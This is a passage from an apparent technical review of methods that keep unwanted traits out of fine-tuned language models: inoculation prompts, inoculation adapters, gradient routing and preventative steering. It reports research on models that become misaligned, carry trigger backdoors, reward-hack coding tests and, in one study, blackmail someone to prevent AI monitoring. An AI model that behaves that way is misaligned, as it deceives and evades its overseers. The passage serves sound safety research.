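The 95% confidence intervals for these averages are wide, and the ranking changes from setup to setup. Riché and colleagues conclude that the size of any advantage the adapters have over prompting and steering is uncertain. They chose three of the nine setups because prompting was likely to fail there, which favours the adapters. In the four misalignment setups, they reported the best of three versions of prompting and of steering but used the first inoculation adapter they trained, which favours prompting and steering. The intervals for single setups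 are probably too narrow, because they reflect variation between answers but not between training runs. Results on HANS varied a lot between training runs.

### Gates that turn the adapter down

In a comment under the blog post that announced the paper, *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, one of the researchers explains why the model loses some of the desired trait when the plain adapter is removed. The model learns that trait partly on the condition that the undesired one is also present. To reduce this loss, Riché and colleagues added gates that can turn the inoculation adapter down during training.

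For each token, the gate takes the layer's input x and computes

g(x) = σ(Ux + c)

where U and c are learned and σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. There is one number for each rank of the adapter, 32 by default. The adapter's contribution changes from B₁A₁x to B₁(g(x) ⊙ A₁x), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gates start half open and have a learning rate 30 times that of the task adapter, so that they adjust first.

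A second version uses the same gate to turn the task adapter the opposite way:

B₁(g(x) ⊙ A₁x) + B₂((1 − g(x)) ⊙ A₂x)

Where the inoculation adapter is fully on, the task adapter is off and learns nothing.

The gated adapter kept about as much of the desired trait as preventative steering and suppressed more of the undesired one. The complementary version kept about as much of the desired trait as ordinary fine-tuning and suppressed the undesired one about as much as steering did. Removing the gates may account for part of that retention, because the task adapter then runs at full strength on tokens where it had been turned down during training, which could strengthen everything it learned. In three setups, the complementary version's answers were less coherent than those of a model trained on clean data.

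The learned mixin of Clark and colleagues has a gate for a similar reason. Its gate can strengthen or weaken the absorber, while an adapter's gates can only weaken it. If either kind of gate closes, the main model can learn the unwanted feature, so Clark and colleagues added an entropy penalty to discourage this. Riché and colleagues add no such penalty, and both of their gated versions suppress the undesired trait less than the plain adapter does, as we would expect if the gates partly closed.

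A reader of the blog post asked whether the inoculation adapter should also keep learning, but more slowly, so that it could adjust as the model changes. The researcher had tried this in one setup and recalled that it gave little extra suppression and a significant loss of the desired trait. An adapter that keeps learning can absorb the desired trait too. This favours freezing the absorber, but the evidence is a single informal trial, and training both models together worked well in the debiasing experiments of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues.

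### Does the adapter have to carry the trait?

In one of two controls, Riché and colleagues replaced the inoculation adapter with one that had random weights of the same overall size. In every setup, the result was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, so merely attaching frozen weights doesn't protect the model.

The other control was an adapter for an unrelated trait, such as a misalignment adapter in the setup where the undesired trait was capital letters. In several setups it suppressed the undesired trait somewhat, though much less than the adapter for that trait did, and it also weakened the desired trait. Riché and colleagues suspect that conditionalization caused these effects. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) defines conditionalization as a learned trait appearing only when specific features of the context are present.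 The unrelated adapter is one such feature, because it is present for every training example and removed afterwards.

Some of the right adapter's effect may have the same cause. Comparing it with the unrelated adapter therefore measures absorption better than comparing it with ordinary fine-tuning. The right adapter still does clearly better than the unrelated one, which is the best evidence in either paper that the absorber works by supplying the trait.

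The adapter doesn't need training data that resemble the task. In six setups, Riché and colleagues also trained adapters on the same user messages as the task data, with answers rewritten to show only the undesired trait. They measured suppression as

(U_ordinary − U_method) / (U_ordinary − U_untrained)

where U is how strongly a model shows the undesired trait. The score is 1 if the method brings the trait back to its level before fine-tuning and 0 if it does no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The matched adapters scored about the same as those trained on unrelated text.

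A developer can choose training data for an inoculation adapter that show the undesired trait and little else. Most bias-only models lack this advantage because they train on the same labelled data as the main model, and so can absorb part of the real task. An inoculation adapter can still absorb useful behaviour along with the trait. The Gemma base model had no training in following instructions, so an adapter trained on sycophantic conversations would have absorbed instruction-following as well as sycophancy. Riché and colleagues therefore first trained a temporary adapter for following instructions and kept it attached while they trained the inoculation adapter, which then had only the sycophancy left to learn.

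### A cipher that no prompt can bring out

Inoculation prompting needs a prompt that makes the model show the undesired trait before fine-tuning, which is impossible if the model can't yet do what the prompt asks. To test such a case, Riché and colleagues invented a cipher that moves the first letter of each word 7 places along the alphabet, the second letter 8 places, and so on, so that "oui" becomes "vcr". They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 50,000 answers written in French and then enciphered. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not to use the cipher. The inoculation prompt explained the cipher's rule in full, but the model couldn't apply it.

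With each kind of inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although it never saw an unenciphered French word in training. With inoculation prompting, it learned the cipher.

A bias-only model that acts on output probabilities probably couldn't keep the main model from learning the cipher, because the main model would still have to raise the probability of enciphered French words. An adapter inside the network can do the enciphering, so the task adapter only has to learn French.

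In the hate speech setup, the safety-trained model refused to follow the inoculation prompt, and the prompt again failed to suppress the trait. All three kinds of adapter worked. With the Gemma base model, only the adapters reduced sycophancy, and only partly. Preventative steering worked well in the cipher and hate speech setups. Absorption doesn't easily explain its success with the cipher, because Riché and colleagues built the steering vector from prompts that the model couldn't carry out.

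### Tests for leftover triggers

An inoculation prompt can leave a model that shows the undesired trait again when it meets a similar prompt. No user can reattach a deleted adapter by typing, so Riché and colleagues expected fewer of these triggers. They tested three setups with system prompts that don't ask for the trait but

- negate the inoculation prompt ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant"),
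- copy its sentence structure,
- use its keywords harmlessly, or
- refer to the subject of the training data ("You work at an adventure sports retailer").

The plain adapter created no new triggers in any of the three setups. The gated adapter left a few weak triggers in one setup. The complementary version left clear triggers in two, though they were weaker than those left by inoculation prompting.

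Hand-written prompts can miss unfamiliar kinds of triggers. In two of the misalignment setups, Riché and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 hold 20 conversations with each trained model and search for messages that brought out harmful behaviour. They collected the 50 worst messages from each model and tried them all on every model. These messages didn't make the models trained with plain or gated adapters significantly more misaligned than the original model. They call this weak evidence that few triggers remain.

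The adapters do not prevent one clear effect of the harmful data. When a prompt directly requests the undesired trait, models trained with the adapters often show more of it than models trained on clean data. Riché and colleagues' working hypothesis is that fine-tuning on such data makes models less likely to refuse, regardless of the method.

By contrast, Zhou and colleagues' chatbot kept refusing direct harmful requests, most likely because the absorbers had different training data. Their security vector was trained on harmful answers to harmful requests, so it absorbed the loss of refusals. Most of the inoculation adapters were trained on ordinary conversations with the answers rewritten, so they had little opportunity to absorb that loss.

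The adapters are also untested in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers. *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* warns that an attached adapter would probably distort which answers the model generates.

### Absorption when some of the data have no labels

In the work described so far, the absorber is finished before the main training begins. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) instead create one during training. They set aside a small region of the network, train mainly that region on examples they have labelled as unwanted, and delete it at the end.

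To do this they use a mask m, which acts only on the gradient. In code, they replace an activation a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The sum always equals a, so the prediction and the loss don't change. The gradient that flows back through the activation is m times its usual size. With m = 0, the weights behind that activation get no update through it.

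A bias-only model or an inoculation adapter lowers the loss, which shrinks the gradients for all the weights being trained. A mask does not lower the loss, but instead controls which weights are updated.

Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories about trees and forests, which made up a fifth of the data. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers, routed the forest stories to these neurons, and later deleted the neurons. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this method removed more of what the model had learned from them than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. The model also got worse at other stories, especially when they routed more data.

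They call this effect absorption and explain it in three steps. First, training on the labelled stories builds features for forests in the chosen region. Second, those features are also active on unlabelled forest stories, where they improve the prediction. Third, the rest of the network therefore gets a weaker training signal to learn the same features. The second step is the same mechanism as in a product of experts. The region trained with the mask lowers the loss on examples without a label, although the mask itself doesn't.

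A comparison by Cloud and colleagues supports the explanation. They also tried a design with a separate forest module that ran only on labelled forest stories. The module couldn't help predict unlabelled forest stories, and the method failed when labels were incomplete.

The forest experiment doesn't isolate absorption, though. For the most typical forest words, Cloud and colleagues set the mask outside the region to −0.75, which trains the rest of the network away from those words and could counteract what the unlabelled stories teach. Their preliminary measurements suggest that the negative mask isn't the main cause of the result, since the final model did worse on unrouted words than a model trained without forest stories, but better on routed words.

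*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives cleaner evidence because its masks use zeros and never negative values. It also applies the masks to the gradients of the weights, since masking activations disturbs the training of other weights and still lets some unwanted updates through. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on English and Spanish stories, with a region set aside for Spanish. Unlabeled Spanish stories mainly changed the Spanish region, even though no mask restricted their updates to it. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but even the largest is far smaller than a current chatbot.

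Shilov and colleagues also trained on a quarter of the English stories with the Spanish region switched off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. Training with inoculation adapters has no such step. The task adapter runs without the inoculation adapter only after training, which may be one reason it loses part of the desired trait.

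## Does an inoculation prompt play the part of a bias-only model?

An inoculation prompt partly fills the role of a bias-only model. Like a bias-only model, a good inoculation prompt makes the unwanted behaviour likely before training starts, so the model has less to learn. Most of the experiments fit this account. But unlike a bias-only model, a prompt works through the weights being trained, so its effect can grow or fade during training. The data for traits also tend to lack the exceptions that a product of experts relies on.

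### What a prompt does to one token

Suppose a training answer starts with "Hola" and the model gives that token a probability of 0.01. The loss on the token is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the upward push on its logit is 0.99. If adding the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" raises the probability to 0.6, the loss drops to about 0.5 nats and the push to 0.40. A bias-only model that raised the combined probability to 0.6 would reduce the push by the same amount.

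The prompt also reduces how far training has to raise the odds of "Hola". It has already raised them from 1:99 to 3:2, a factor of about 150. If 90% of the training answers start with "Hola", training has to bring the odds to 9:1, which means multiplying them by almost 900 without the prompt but only by 6 with it. In a product of experts, the absorber's factor of 150 would stay fixed, so the main model alone would end up giving "Hola" a probability of about 6% instead of 90%.

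A prompt can reduce how far training has to move the model without visibly bringing out the trait. If the prompt raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, training still pushes the token up almost as strongly and the token still rarely appears in sampled answers, but its odds are about 100 times higher.

### Which prompts work

Tan and colleagues tested the Spanish case on GPT-4.1. They rewrote the answers to grade-school maths problems in Spanish and capital letters, fine-tuned the model on them, and then gave it unrelated requests. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When they included a prompt about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and never used capitals. The Spanish prompt also made GPT-4.1 learn to use capitals less well, which did not happen with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller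 model.

They also tracked Qwen's probabilities during training, always under a neutral prompt. When the training prompt asked for Spanish, English answers in capitals soon became very likely, while the probability of lower-case Spanish answers levelled off early.

For emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and unpopular tastes in art and music. A single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced misalignment from all three. The last result is surprising because unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, aren't malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still treats such answers as signs of malice, and that the prompt works by "explaining away" the malice, so the model's general character has to change less to fit the answers. The models kept the narrow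 behaviour, such as writing insecure code, even without the prompt.

An inoculation prompt has to describe the behaviour. For insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often has a subtle error protected the model. A placebo with nearly the same wording, which said only that users often ask for code, did not, and neither did a meaningless string.

A harder test used 6,000 coding requests with a trigger string and insecure answers, and 6,000 with no trigger and secure answers. The evil-assistant prompt was much less effective in this test. A prompt describing an assistant that is evil only when the request contains an unusual token largely stopped the trigger from working. Clark and colleagues' plain product had a weakness similar to the evil-assistant prompt's when the bias-only model had no information about whether the shortcut applied.

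The best evidence that the prompt works by bringing out the trait comes from a prompt that doesn't name it. Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on answers in Spanish and capitals. "You are Bob" protected the model from learning Spanish about as well as an explicit prompt did, though it hadn't before the first round of training. "You are Alice" protected less well against capitals, and it is unclear why.

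### Does a stronger prompt protect better?

Wichers and colleagues proposed choosing the prompt that most strongly elicits the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. They tested this rule in four settings. The last column gives the correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour and how well it protected the model.

| Training data | Wanted | Unwanted | A prompt that worked | Correlation |
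|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Working Python | Code that passes only the visible test | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews | Correct ratings | Higher ratings if a review mentions ambiance | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment" | 0.90 |
| Greatest common divisors | Correct answers | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | "Behave as if the above solution is correct" | 0.57 |
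| Replies on Reddit | Persuasive replies | Harassment | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" | 0.69 |

Inoculation helped in all four settings. On the coding problems, the Qwen 2 base model trained only on cheating solutions, but with two of the four prompts it solved more problems than before training. It probably learned syntax and the answer format from those solutions. On the restaurant reviews, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

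The correlations probably overstate how useful the rule is for choosing between reasonable prompts, because Wichers and colleagues included neutral and unrelated prompts. Those prompts neither bring out the behaviour nor protect against it, which raises the correlation. In the sycophancy setting, three prompts brought out a lot of agreement but protected poorly. Small changes in wording also mattered. For example, "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did much worse than the version in the table.

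Training with instructions to praise the user reduced the model's praise but not its agreement with wrong answers. Each prompt absorbed only the behaviour it described, even though the training answers always combined praise and agreement.

Some prompts protected a model without visibly bringing out the behaviour. None of the coding prompts made the Qwen 2 base model cheat before training. A prompt with an example of a cheating solution didn't make Mixtral cheat either, but it was still among the better prompts. The prompts may have raised the probability of cheating from very low to low, as in the second token example, though Wichers and colleagues didn't measure this.

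Safety training can also keep a prompt from bringing out the trait. Riché and colleagues found that their misalignment prompts often failed to bring it out, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. They wrote ten variations and chose the best, "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

### How much of the trait remains?

In an appendix, Wichers and colleagues give a rough formula for the result. Let T₀ be how strongly the model shows a trait under ordinary prompts before fine-tuning, Tₛ how strongly it shows the trait with the inoculation prompt, and T\* how strongly the training answers show it. If training succeeds in matching the answers, the trait's level under ordinary prompts afterwards is

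T₀ + k(T\* − Tₛ)

The bracketed term is the change that training makes with the prompt present, and k is the share of that change that carries over when the prompt is absent.

Suppose the levels are on a scale from 0 to 100, with T₀ = 20, T\* = 80 and k = 1. Ordinary training raises the trait to 80. A prompt that raises the trait to 60 before training leaves it at 40 afterwards, and a prompt that raises it to 80 leaves it at 20, where it started. A prompt that raises it to 90 leaves it at 10, below its starting level. An overconfident bias-only model causes the same overcompensation.

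In the formula, absorption raises Tₛ, while conditionalization lowers k, which weakens everything the model learns. With k = 0.5, a wanted trait that starts at 20 and reaches 80 in ordinary training would reach only 50, even if the prompt had no effect on it. Unrelated prompts could protect a model only by lowering k, and they protected poorly in all four settings.

Wichers and colleagues measured k by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on answers with two chosen traits. Across 32 combinations of training data, prompt and measured trait, k was consistently close to 1, though a little lower for large changes. This supports absorption, but only for stylistic traits in one model. Riché and Warncke found more conditionalization in other settings. When they varied the wording of the inoculation prompt during training, inoculation often suppressed the unwanted trait much less, so part of the original protection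 probably came from repeating a fixed prompt.

The experiments also showed that a prompt can block a trait it doesn't ask for. When the training answers were playful and brief, a prompt asking for brevity kept the model from becoming brief and let it become playful. But when they were empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playfulness also blocked empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. Bias-only models that have learned part of the real task cause the same problem.

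### Dividing the trait out of the reward

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a mathematical account that comes close to a product of experts. They start from training with a reward, where the developer gives each answer y to a request x a score r(x, y) and penalises the model for moving too far from its original version. If π₀ gives the original model's probabilities and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model is

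π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

A reward usually combines several qualities, such as helpfulness, honesty and a pleasant style. Bhalla and colleagues treat it as a product of classifiers, one for each concept:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · c₁(x, y)^(1/β) · c₂(x, y)^(1/β) · …

where cᵢ measures how strongly the answer shows concept i. If one of these concepts is unwanted, the developer would like to divide its factor out. This requires the concepts to be statistically independent, an assumption much like the one behind the product of experts.

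An inoculation prompt s can do the dividing. Its effect on an answer is

A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, s) − log π₀(y | x)

which is large for answers that the prompt makes much more likely. Write q(y | x) for the probability of each answer in the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning then acts like a reward of β log(q / π₀), since it rewards answers that are more common in the data than in the original model's output. With the prompt in place, the original model already accounts for part of the difference, and the *residual reward* is

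r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · A(x, y)

apart from a term that is the same for every answer. If the change from training carries over fully to ordinary prompts, which is the case k = 1, the final model can be set beside the debiased model from the division rule of Xiong and colleagues:

| Method | Final probabilities are proportional to |
|---|---|
| Product of experts | p(c \| x) / b |
| Inoculation prompt, if k = 1 | q(y \| x) / exp(A) |

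So the counterpart of the bias-only prediction b is exp(A), the ratio of the prompted to the unprompted probability. In the "Hola" example, exp(A) is 60 for "Hola" and about 0.4 for all other first words together. Dividing the data's 0.9 and 0.1 by these numbers and rescaling gives 6% for "Hola", as before. The equation doesn't establish that the change will carry over, which is why the measurements of k matter.

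Bhalla and colleagues also propose a version for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is

L = −log σ(βΔ + λΔA)

Here σ turns log-odds into a probability, Δ is how strongly training has favoured the preferred answer over the other, ΔA is how strongly the prompt favours it over the other, and λ is a weight. Adding log-odds multiplies the odds, so this *is* a product of experts for a choice between two answers. The original model computes ΔA, so the absorber also stays fixed.

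To test the general idea, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on a large public dataset and planted five traits in it: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote 5% of the example answers to show the trait, then replaced 5% of the preference pairs with pairs in which only the preferred answer showed it. The model learned all five traits. Inoculation prompting, steering, and subtracting a trait score from the reward each substantially reduced the traits. Removing individual tokens from the training data worked less reliably for broad traits, which don't depend on particular words.

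These results fit the equation but don't test it closely, because a drop in a trait doesn't show that training removed exactly the factor A. Inoculation also worked less well on problems already in the data. Bhalla and colleagues left it out of their experiments on preference pairs that taught the model to comply with harmful requests, because they couldn't get consistent improvements with it. When they targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, most of their methods reduced other habits too, which is expected when the concepts aren't independent.

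### Reinforcement learning

So far the training answers have been fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and a reward strengthens the successful ones, so a prompt changes the training data as well as the loss, while a bias-only model leaves the data unchanged.

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues applied inoculation to *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. In their experiments, according to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models trained with a prompt that called hacking acceptable still hacked but didn't become broadly misaligned. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used inoculation in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

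Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect by training Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that the model was rewarded for cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in other situations, such as one where they could blackmail someone to prevent the monitoring of AI systems. Models trained with the inoculation prompt also learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that never did. Jose and Stastny also mention that another group tried to replicate the effect and found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

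This is a different kind of explaining away. Under this prompt, cheating "is considered aligned behavior in this case", so it no longer implies a malicious character, which is the trait to avoid. The prompt weakens the link between the behaviour and the trait, whereas the evil-assistant prompt of Tan and colleagues supplies the trait, as a bias-only model supplies a shortcut. Product-of-experts debiasing has no counterpart to weakening that link.

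Inoculation has had mixed results in preventing the cheating itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time with the training prompt and almost never without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without inoculation cheated on about 50% of coding tasks under its training prompt. With inoculation, the rate was 23% to 45% across four test prompts.

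A prompt that permits cheating can also make a model discover how to cheat sooner. A related method by Azarbal and colleagues, *recontextualization*, avoids this by having the model generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then training it on them under a prompt that permits misbehaviour. The permissive prompt therefore affects the loss but not the answers, which makes it more like a bias-only model. This prompt may also elicit more of the trait than the answers contain. In the formula of Wichers and colleagues, Tₛ would then exceed T\*, and training would push the trait below its starting level.

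Jose and Stastny also tried to build the inoculation into the model beforehand by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even in debates, but became *more* misaligned after the same reinforcement learning. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny argue that the documents failed to override the existing association between hacking and misalignment. Evidently, an explanation can fail to absorb the trait even when the model endorses it.

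### Where the comparison breaks down

A prompt acts on the network's activations, not directly on its output probabilities. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) provides some evidence of this. Across two behaviours and two sizes of Qwen2.5, a new prompt brought back the suppressed behaviour more strongly when it produced internal states like those from training. Similarity between internal states predicted the return better than similarity in wording or meaning, though the evidence is only correlational. Acting inside the network can be an advantage because a prompt's effect can vary between examples, as the gate in a learned mixin does. But a prompt can't elicit a behaviour the model isn't capable of, as the cipher experiment showed.

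The shared weights make the outcome harder to predict. Write the log-odds of the trait in training as a + e, where a is the model's general tendency to show the trait and e is what the prompt adds. The training data constrain only the sum. In the "Hola" example, a starts at −4.6 and e at 5.0, and training has to raise the sum from 0.4 to 2.2. At least three outcomes fit the data equally well:

| What training changes | Final a | Final e | Probability of "Hola" without the prompt |
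|---|---|---|---|
| Only the general tendency, as in a product of experts | −2.8 | 5.0 | 6% |
| Only the response to the prompt | −4.6 | 6.8 | 1% |
| Both, until the prompt has no effect | 2.2 | 0 | 90% |

So an inoculation prompt can protect better than a frozen bias-only model, or not at all. The learned mixin's gate has the same ambiguity. One experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) came close to the middle row. The trained models never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt but did so 90% of the time under the inoculation prompt. There are also signs of the last row. In preliminary experiments on coding and Reddit replies, Wichers and colleagues found that longer training weakened the protection, perhaps because it overrode the model's original understanding of the prompt. They suggest mixing in instruction-following data to prevent this.

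Trait datasets also often have the trait in every example. In the earlier "nobody" example, 10 exceptions in 100 were enough to cancel the pressure to learn the shortcut. If all 100 training answers are in Spanish and the prompt makes Spanish 60% likely, the total push toward Spanish at the start of training is 40, with nothing to offset it. Even at 90%, the push is 10. A prompt therefore has to elicit a universal trait almost every time to remove the pressure to learn it.

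Developers can add the missing exceptions. When Tan and colleagues mixed Spanish answers with French ones and inoculated only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) generalizes this as *stratified inoculation prompting*, which adds clean examples that show only the wanted trait and carry other prompts, including neutral ones and ones that negate the inoculation prompt. In a comparison by Africa and Holmes on reckless sports advice, the stratified version leaked less of the unwanted trait and kept more of the wanted one than ordinary inoculation, varied wording or inoculation adapters. But unlike the absorber in a product of experts, which is active on every example, exceptions included, the inoculation prompt is present only when the unwanted trait is, so the model also learns to use the prompt as a cue.

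The goals also differ. A debiased classifier still has to choose the right label, so a bias-only model fails if it leaves the classifier nothing to learn. The developer doesn't want the model to learn an unwanted trait at all, since the original model already speaks English and doesn't give malicious advice. Inoculation therefore has an easier task with the trait, and the difficulty is in teaching the wanted behaviour from the same answers. The restaurant reviews are an intermediate case, because the model has to rate them correctly without the shortcut but could already judge sentiment before fine-tuning.

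No published work appears to link inoculation prompting to product-of-experts debiasing, although the explanations for why they work are very similar. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) explains that a product of experts makes the main model learn unbiased behaviour because "the bias is already being provided". In their blog post, Wichers and colleagues write that a model that already cheats when prompted "does not need to specifically learn that behavior". Tan and colleagues instead suggest that inoculation may resemble gradient routing, except that it ties the trait to a cue in the prompt rather than a region of the network. Bhalla and colleagues group inoculation with steering, reward shaping and data filtering.

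## Does preventative steering absorb a trait or push against it?

At low strength, a steering vector absorbs a trait much as a bias-only model absorbs a shortcut. At the strengths that protect a model best, the vector supplies more of the trait than is needed to fit the training data, so training pushes the model away from the trait. This push helps explain why steering can weaken traits the model already had, which inoculation prompts barely do. But it accounts for only part of steering's protection, and for little or none of the protection that inoculation prompts give.

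### Two explanations of the same method

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues build the vector from the model's own answers. Grant and colleagues follow their procedure, which has three steps for the trait "evil":

1. Ask the model questions that tend to bring out the trait, once with a system prompt that begins "You are an evil assistant" and once with "You are a helpful assistant."
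2. Have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Keep a pair of answers only if the first scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50.
3. At each layer, average the activations over the tokens of the answers, and subtract the helpful average from the evil one.

This gives one vector v per layer. During fine-tuning, Grant and colleagues add εv to every token's activations at layer 20 of the model's 28. They keep the vector fixed and train only a LoRA adapter.

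Chen and colleagues explain that the vector protects the model by already moving the activations towards the trait, which relieves the pressure on the weights to change in that direction. *Anatomy of Post-Training* formalises the same idea by using the steered model, instead of a prompted one, to supply the factor that training divides out. By contrast, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) say in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that the vector forces training to move the weights *away* from the trait to compensate.

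If steering only relieves the pressure to learn the trait, the trait should end up near its level before fine-tuning, but it can end up lower if training pushes against the vector.

Both explanations fit the basic finding that steering works. Chen and colleagues found that it suppressed unwanted traits during training on data that normally cause them, and largely preserved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Kaczér and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B with four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4% to 26% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Steering with an "evil" vector reduced this to 0.1% to 1.8%. An evil-assistant prompt was much less effective on this model, leaving 2% to 18%, though it worked well on a 32-billion-parameter version. Across the nine setups that Riché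 and colleagues compared, steering and prompting worked about equally well overall.

### Similar protection, opposite effects on the loss

Grant and colleagues tested the explanation by comparing steering with inoculation prompting on the same model and data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,681 malicious answers to ordinary questions. For example, one user asks how to help someone become more open to different perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting and isolation.

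To compare preventative steering and inoculation prompting fairly, at similar strengths, Grant and colleagues made a version of the data in which every answer was also in capital letters. They chose settings that let the model learn about half as much capitalisation as it would without either method. These were a vector strength of ε = 2 and a bank of three inoculation prompts, with one drawn at random for each example. The size of the bank had a large effect. After training, the model's "evil" score was 2 out of 100 with one fixed prompt, 32 with three prompts and 76 with ten.

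The table shows results on the ordinary version of the data. The loss is the average per token, measured with the vector or prompt in place before any training.

| Added during training | "Evil" score afterwards | Loss before training (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.7 | 3.70 |
| "Evil" vector | 33.3 | 3.97 |
| "Evil" prompts | 31.6 | 3.36 |
| Random vector of the same length | About 90 | 3.94 |
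| Neutral prompts | About 87 | 3.83 |

If the vector or prompt explains away the malicious content, it should make the training answers more likely and so lower the loss. The prompts lower the loss, but the vector raises it about as much as a random vector does, and the random vector gives almost no protection.

The vector lowers the loss at strengths of up to 1, and the loss is lowest at 0.75. But the protection keeps improving at much higher strengths. The "evil" score falls from 63 at a strength of 1 to 33 at 2 and 3 at 9. So steering doesn't need to lower the loss to protect the model.

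The controls also test whether any fixed addition could serve as a cue that the model associates with the trait. Random additions, neutral additions and a sycophancy vector all barely helped. Sycophancy prompts had less predictable effects, with final "evil" scores from 12 to 84 depending on the wording.

Preventative steering still leaves some conditionalization. Grant and colleagues normally test with the system prompt they used in training. When they switched to Qwen's default system prompt, the "evil" score fell from 33 to 5 in the steered model and from 32 to 1 in the inoculated model, but by only 7 points in the model trained with neither method. So most of the trait that remained in the steered and inoculated models was tied to the training context.

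### Which way training pushes

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the data, but not which way training will move it. For that, Grant and colleagues compare the gradient with the persona vector. Let h be the activations for one token at layer 20. The loss would fall fastest if h moved in the direction −∂L/∂h. The *gradient cosine* measures how far this direction agrees with the vector v:

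C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v) = −(∂L/∂h · v) / (‖∂L/∂h‖ ‖v‖)

They average C over the tokens. A positive value means training pushes the activations towards the trait, and a negative value means it pushes them away. The values are small because the activations have thousands of dimensions and most of the model's errors have little to do with the trait.

Before training, the cosine on the "evil" data is +0.0122 without any intervention. Inoculation prompts reduce it to +0.0023, close to zero, while with neutral prompts it is +0.0145. The steering vector makes it negative, at −0.0214.

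The cosine is only a rough guide to what the model will learn, because training changes the weights and doesn't change the activations directly. Grant and colleagues therefore took a single training step on each of 100 "evil" examples, then measured the activations with the vector and prompts removed. Compared with an unprotected step, steering turned the change at layer 20 away from the trait in all 100 cases, and prompts did so in 93.

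The cosine and the loss are closely linked. Training adds the vector at every token t, so the chain rule gives

dL/dε = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ) · v

The right-hand side is the negative of the total push along the vector. Strengthening the vector lowers the loss while training pushes towards the trait, and raises it once training pushes away. The loss is therefore lowest at the vector strength where the total push changes sign.

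The cosine weights every token equally, so it changes sign near the loss minimum but not exactly at it. In the main experiment, the loss was lowest at a steering strength of 0.75, and the cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. Across 44 combinations of vector, data and prompt, the two points were never more than 0.41 apart. When Grant and colleagues used the "evil" prompts and the vector together, the loss minimum fell to a strength of 0.25, apparently because the prompts supplied much of what the vector would otherwise have added.

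A product of experts behaves in the same way. With two equally common labels, a cue that is right 80% of the time and a main model that has learned nothing, the loss is 0.69 nats without a bias-only model. It falls to 0.50 when the bias-only model gives the cued label its correct probability of 80%. At 95% the loss rises to 0.64, and at 99% it reaches 0.93, which is worse than having no bias-only model. Above 80%, the bias-only model is overconfident, and training overcompensates by pushing the main model away from the cued label. By this comparison, a vector strength of 0.75 corresponds to a well-calibrated bias-only model and a strength of 2 to a very overconfident one.

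This comparison is an interpretation that Grant and colleagues don't draw. One weakness is that training also pushes against a random vector along its own direction, even though that direction has no trait to oversupply. Some of the push against the "evil" vector may therefore just correct for displaced activations, whatever they represent. An overconfident bias-only model has no such side effect, because it only adds too much probability to particular answers.

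### Traits the model already had

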